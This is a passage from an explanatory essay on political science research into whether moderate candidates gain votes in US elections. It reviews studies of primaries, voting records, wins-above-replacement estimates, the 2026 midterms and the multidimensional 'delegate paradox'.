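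Only 113 of the 234 primaries were close by Hall and Thompson's main definition, too few for chance to even out the differences between districts. Once they controlled for the presidential vote, seven of their eight estimates of the penalty for extremist nominees fell to 4 points or less, and they could no longer detect an effect on turnout. In a larger sample of 905 primaries from 1980 to 2012, the same adjustment left a penalty of 4 to 5 points. They still trust the method for long periods, but not for judging whether the penalty has changed recently.

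### Voting records and a shrinking reward

Other researchers compare incumbents' voting records with their results at the next election, as Brandice Canes-Wrone, David Brady and John Cogan (2002) did for House elections from 1956 to 1996. An incumbent who moved from the middle of the party to its extreme lost 1 to 3 percentage points of the vote. This may understate the reward for moderation, because legislators who expect a hard race have the most reason to moderate, and they would have done badly anyway.

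Later studies found a smaller reward for moderation. Wilkins (2012) extended the earlier analysis and estimated that the reward was close to zero in the most recent decade studied. Montagnes and Rogowski (2015) compared successive challengers to the same incumbent in more than 400 elections between 1996 and 2006, and found little sign that moderate challengers did better.

Bonica and Gary Cox dated the change to 1994, when control of the House became competitive after decades of Democratic majorities. Activists, donors and voters then began to treat each race as part of the fight for a majority. Members were blamed for their party's positions however they had voted themselves, so they lost little by voting with the party. Canes-Wrone and Kistner (2022), in *Out of Step and Still in Congress?*, found that the penalty for extremism declined gradually from 1980, with no sudden break in 1994.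 The decline was consistent only for challengers. For incumbents, the penalty fell, stayed the same or rose, depending on the measure.

If voters mostly judge candidates by their party, a moderate candidate may gain nothing even though the whole party would gain by moderating. This matters because the median voter theorem is about the platforms of two competing parties, while nearly all the evidence is about individual candidates. The commentator Matthew Yglesias argues that Democrats would benefit from moderating together, because individual moderates could then escape the party's reputation. Noahpinion's *Moderation is good for its own sake* calls this plausible but untested.

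### Whether winners move towards the voters

A reward for moderation can bring parties together only if politicians respond to it. Lee, Moretti and Butler tested whether they do in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* (2004), using House elections from 1946 to 1995. They measured voting records with the scores that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group, gives each member based on about 20 important votes per Congress. The scores run from 0 to 100, and higher scores are more liberal.

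"Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?" looked at 915 US House races in which the Democrat got between 48 and 52 per cent of the vote. The districts that Democrats barely won were much like those that Republicans barely won, but the Democratic winners scored 47.6 points higher on a 100-point scale of how liberal their votes in Congress were. The gap between the parties in Congress is therefore not only a result of their members representing different kinds of places.

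Lee and colleagues then looked at the next election. The party that barely won the first race was 48 percentage points more likely to win the second, because holding a seat is an advantage. If candidates ignored their chances of winning and always voted the same way, a narrow Democratic win should raise the district's score in the following Congress by 0.48 × 47.6, or about 22.8 points. If candidates responded to their chances, the rise should be larger, because a Democrat defending the seat could be more liberal with less risk of losing, and a Republican trying to take it would have to move left.

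The actual rise was 21.2 points, so there was no sign of a response. The result was similar in every decade and with other measures of voting. *A Replication of “Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?”* (Button 2018) confirmed it with newer methods and data up to 2012. Lee and colleagues think, as Alesina argued, that candidates cannot make believable promises to moderate. *How is voting (not) like buying a hot dog?* adds that a party's old reputation can outlast a real change of position, and that voters may suspect a candidate of moving only because it is convenient.

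The test does not show whether moderation wins votes, because legislators might be ignoring a real reward or there might be no reward. It also does not rule out that voters influence policy by choosing between candidates. Matsusaka (2026) found evidence that they do by comparing legislators' votes on particular laws with their constituents' votes on the same laws in state referendums. Legislators did not reliably match their constituents more often when elections were competitive or the media paid more attention. Instead, the evidence suggested that voters picked people who already shared their views.

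### Performance against expectation

Since 2025, much of the argument has been about a statistic called *wins above replacement*, or WAR, which analysts borrowed from baseball. Analysts estimate how an ordinary candidate of the same party would have done in a race, and attribute the difference between that estimate and the actual result to the real candidate.

Split Ticket's *Are Moderates More Electable?* (2025) used eight years of these estimates to argue that moderates do better, contrary to research by Bonica that found little connection between moderation and electability. G. Elliott Morris built a rival model and reported in Strength In Numbers' *Moderation is not a silver bullet* that moderates did not do substantially better than their party's average member in 2024, although the reward for moderation had once been large.

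In October 2025 the *New York Times* argued that moderate candidates for Congress ran about 4 points ahead of others. It identified moderates partly by which campaign groups had endorsed them. Morris (2025) objected to the newspaper's methods in *The New York Times is wrong about the electoral value of moderation*. *The New York Times' "Moderation Advantage" Is a Statistical Illusion* reports that the advantage vanishes after controlling for money and incumbency. Lakshya Jain of Split Ticket then reanalysed the newspaper's data for The Argument, controlling for both, and still found moderates ahead.

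Whether to control for campaign money depends on what the estimate is for. Suppose moderates run 4 points ahead of more extreme candidates, and 3 of those points come from the extra money they raise. A party choosing a nominee should care about all 4 points, but only the remaining point shows that voters prefer the moderate's positions. *The WAR war and the electoral benefits of running more moderate candidates* (2025) suggests that the other 3 would be evidence for a "median dollar" instead of a median voter. Controlling for money can also remove too much of the advantage, since donors may give to moderates because they expect voters to like them.

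The two sides still disagreed in early 2026. Bonica and Jake Grumbach argued in Boston Review (2026) that moderation used to help candidates, but that candidates' ideology had little consistent effect on the vote in the Trump era because elections had become national contests between parties.

### The midterms of November 2026

Democrats gained 41 House seats, eight Senate seats and five governorships in the 2026 midterms. According to a *New York Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *Moderate Democrats Increase Their Clout* (2026), moderates in competitive districts and Republican-leaning states won most of the decisive races. Third Way's *Moderates Made Democratic Majorities*, a memo from a group that promotes moderate Democrats, makes the same case. But the results also depend on where candidates ran. The 22 newcomers who won Democratic House primaries with endorsements only from progressive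 and far-left groups ran in districts that Kamala Harris had carried by an average of 26 points in 2024, so few of them could have taken a seat from a Republican.

Abramowitz estimated the effect of moderation in Senate races, accounting for each state's presidential vote and for incumbency. Progressives' margins were on average more than 9 points worse than expected, and moderates' more than 6 points better, according to Longman's *I Don’t Think Moderates Meaningfully Outperformed Progressives in 2026* (2026). Longman accepts that this probably reflects something real, but objects that there were few races and that other things affected them. Abramowitz also found that states' past presidential votes explained much of the variation in the results, according to Political Wire's *Anatomy of a Landslide* (2026). The country had swung towards the Democrats without changing which states leaned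 which way.

In *2026 Election Recap I*, Caley and Wertheimer (2026) compared candidates for different offices on the same ballot in the same precinct, so the voters were the same. They adjusted for money and incumbency. To score ideology, they trained language models to judge from a candidate's website and advertisements which groups in Congress the candidate most resembled. From 2020 to 2024, typical moderates ran 4 or 5 points ahead of typical candidates from their party's flank. In 2026 that lead shrank by almost half.

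On Election Day, Caley and Wertheimer published 51 predictions about which of two candidates would do better. Of the 46 they could check, 35 were right, compared with about 23 expected from guessing. This is better evidence than most in the dispute, because they made the predictions before seeing the results. But the effect is small. They measure the margin between candidates, so they count a 75–25 result as 2 points better than a 74–26 result. A lead of 4 or 5 points is therefore only 2 or 2.5 points of the vote, and the 2026 lead is little more than 1.

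Matt Bruenig thinks most estimates of this kind are unreliable. People's Policy Project's *How Do You Know Which Candidates Performed Well?* (2026) criticises a popular method that adds the same number of points to Harris's 2024 share in every district and treats the result as what an ordinary Democrat would have won. Gaining 10 points means converting half the remaining voters in a district where she won 80 per cent, but one in eight where she won 20 per cent.

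This can make moderates appear to have an advantage when they have none. Suppose a moderate runs where Harris won 40 per cent and a progressive runs where she won 60, and each keeps Harris's voters and wins over 15 per cent of the rest. The moderate gets 49 per cent, a gain of 9 points, and the progressive gets 66, a gain of 6. If the analyst expects both to gain the average of 7.5 points, the moderate appears to have done 1.5 points better than expected and the progressive 1.5 points worse, although they were equally persuasive.

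The candidates also faced different opponents. In Maine, Troy Jackson ran against Susan Collins, who had held her seat for 30 years, while in Texas James Talarico ran against Ken Paxton, a Republican with a history of scandals. In *Did Moderate Democrats Really Outperform the Left?* (2026), a version of the same essay in Jacobin, Bruenig concludes that the moderates' advantage is tiny at best.

Candidates also differ in ways unrelated to policy. Scher (2026), in *Ranking the Best (and Worst) Democratic Senate Candidates*, notes that some of the candidates who most exceeded expectations had backgrounds in the clergy or health care. Candidates can also change their positions while keeping the same label. Aronoff (2026), in *Leftists Weren't the Only Ones Who Moderated In the Midterms*, argues that progressives and centrists both pulled back from some of their earlier stands. If progressives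 moved towards the voters, a small gap between the two groups' election results would not show that moderation had stopped winning votes.

### Candidates who are left on one issue and right on another

These studies all need a score for how moderate a candidate is, but a single score can mislead when there are several issues. David Broockman argued in 2016 that such scores mostly measure how consistently someone takes one side, not how extreme their positions are.

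Suppose a district votes on ten yes-or-no issues, 60 per cent of voters take the liberal side on each, and opinions on different issues are unrelated. The average voter holds six liberal views and four conservative ones, and looks like a moderate. A candidate who agrees with the majority on every issue takes ten liberal positions and looks like an extremist. A rival who takes the same mix of positions as the average voter looks moderate but opposes the majority on four issues.

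If people vote for the candidate who agrees with them on more issues, and those who agree equally with both split evenly, the apparent extremist wins by 65 per cent to 35. Only the four disputed issues affect the result. About 48 per cent of voters are liberal on three or four of them, 18 per cent are liberal on one or none, and the rest are liberal on two. No other set of positions would beat the ten liberal ones, because a majority favours the liberal position on each issue.

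Douglas Ahler and Broockman call this the *delegate paradox*. They found that House members would still look polarized if they represented their constituents' opinions as closely as possible. In their experiments, even people who scored as moderate often preferred politicians who looked polarized to those who looked less so. Part of the distance between the parties on a single axis may come from how researchers measure it. But the paradox cannot explain why similar districts elect such different members depending on which party wins, since their constituents hold similar opinions.

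Voters may also care more about some issues than others. Yglesias thinks a strong break with the party on a few controversial issues is what counts, and that would hardly change an average over hundreds of votes. Outside the Beltway's *A Return to the Median Voter* points out that the median voter in Mississippi has different views from the median voter in Vermont, so a national scale can label a candidate extreme who is close to the median voter in their own state. One contributor to the Boston Review debate argues that the contest between moderates and progressives has little to do with how most voters think.

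### What a party gains by moving on one issue

In *Should the Democrats move to the left on economic policy?*, Gelman and Cai (2007) studied what happens when a party can move on one issue but not on another. In their model, voters' opinions on each issue follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between the two issues is 0.5. Positive numbers are conservative. The Republicans stand at 2 on the economy and 1 on everything else. The Democrats are fixed at −2 on everything else and can choose only their economic position.

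If the economy were the only issue, the Democrats would do best just to the left of the Republicans, at 1.999, and would win almost every vote. When the other issues count too, that position gives them only 31 per cent, because the parties are nearly identical on the economy and the Democrats are further from the average voter on the other issues. The Democrats tie with the Republicans if they take position 1 on the economy, and win about 55 per cent at about 0.1.

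The second issue therefore gives the Democrats a reason to stay apart from the Republicans on the first, but only because the Democrats cannot move on the second and the Republicans do not move at all. The Democrats' best position is also close to the average voter, so moderation still wins votes in this model.

Gelman and Cai tested the idea on the 2004 presidential election, using survey questions that asked people to place themselves, George W. Bush and John Kerry on economic and social issues. Kerry would have gained votes by moving about 1 point to the right on both scales, which ran from −9 to 9 and from −8 to 8. Bush would have gained votes by moving nearly 3 points to the left on the economy and about 2 on social issues. Even at the position that would have won him the most votes, Kerry would have stayed well to the left of Bush.

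These estimates may exaggerate the gains. Gelman and Cai found that people tend to think their own party's candidate agrees with them. If some voters liked Kerry for other reasons and assumed he shared their views, closeness to Kerry would predict their votes without causing them.

### Why a reward need not bring the parties together

Even if moderation wins votes, those votes can change who wins only where the result is in doubt. Suppose moderation adds 2 points to a candidate's share, and forecast errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. In a district forecast to tie, moderation raises the chance of winning from 50 to 66 per cent. Where the party expects 65 per cent of the vote, its chance of winning is above 99 per cent with or without moderation. Around half of House districts in 2008 were nearly this lopsided or more so, giving one party's presidential candidate more than 60 per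 cent of the vote.

In a safe district, the primary effectively decides who wins the seat. Hall and Snyder found that extreme candidates do slightly better than moderates in congressional primaries, but that moderates do better in general elections by enough to cancel this out. The eventual winners are slightly more moderate than the losers.

The two parties' nominees can be far apart even when voters prefer moderates, because voters can choose only from the people who run. If the Democratic candidates in a district stand at −0.5 and −0.3 on a left–right scale and the Republicans at 0.4 and 0.6, the more moderate candidate can win each primary and the nominees will still be 0.7 apart.

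Extremists also often lose primaries. Holtz (2026), in *The Center-Left Outperformed Progressives in House Primaries*, found that 45 per cent of non-incumbent Democrats endorsed only by progressive or far-left groups won, against 90 per cent of those endorsed by centre-left groups, though some groups may just be better at endorsing likely winners. Incumbents rarely lose their party's nomination, and only four lost a primary in 2024, according to Case (2025), in *How Extreme Primary Challengers Increase Polarization in Elections*. Case argues that extreme challengers increase polarization anyway, which is possible if incumbents change their positions to avoid a serious contest.

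In an Astral Codex Ten essay on the median voter theorem, Scott Alexander suggests that donors and volunteers also pull candidates outwards, much like the activists in Campbell and Ackland's model. But Myers (2026), in *Do Donors Punish Extremist Primary Nominees?*, found that donors in general elections have given less to a party after it nominated an extremist, in races for both Congress and state legislatures. Donors as a whole have therefore pulled candidates towards the centre, although the penalty for extremists has fallen by nearly half since about 2000, a period in which the parties moved further apart.

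Parties may also accept fewer votes to pursue the policies they prefer. Gelman and Cai suggest that a candidate might give up about 2 per cent of the vote to be better able to carry out a programme after winning. Alexander adds that this need not put either party at a disadvantage overall. If Democrats insist on more school funding than the median voter wants and Republicans on more military spending, each may still have an even chance of winning, as they would if both moved to the centre.

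Either party could still win more often by moving toward the center alone, and Alexander doubts they have any agreement not to. He thinks each party probably decides how extreme to be based on how extreme the other was last time. He argues that this would explain why presidential elections are so close even though the parties are far apart. The average winning margin over the previous twenty years was 3.5 points. But close elections are weak evidence for his explanation, because they would also occur if most voters never switched parties and the two sides happened to be about equal in size.
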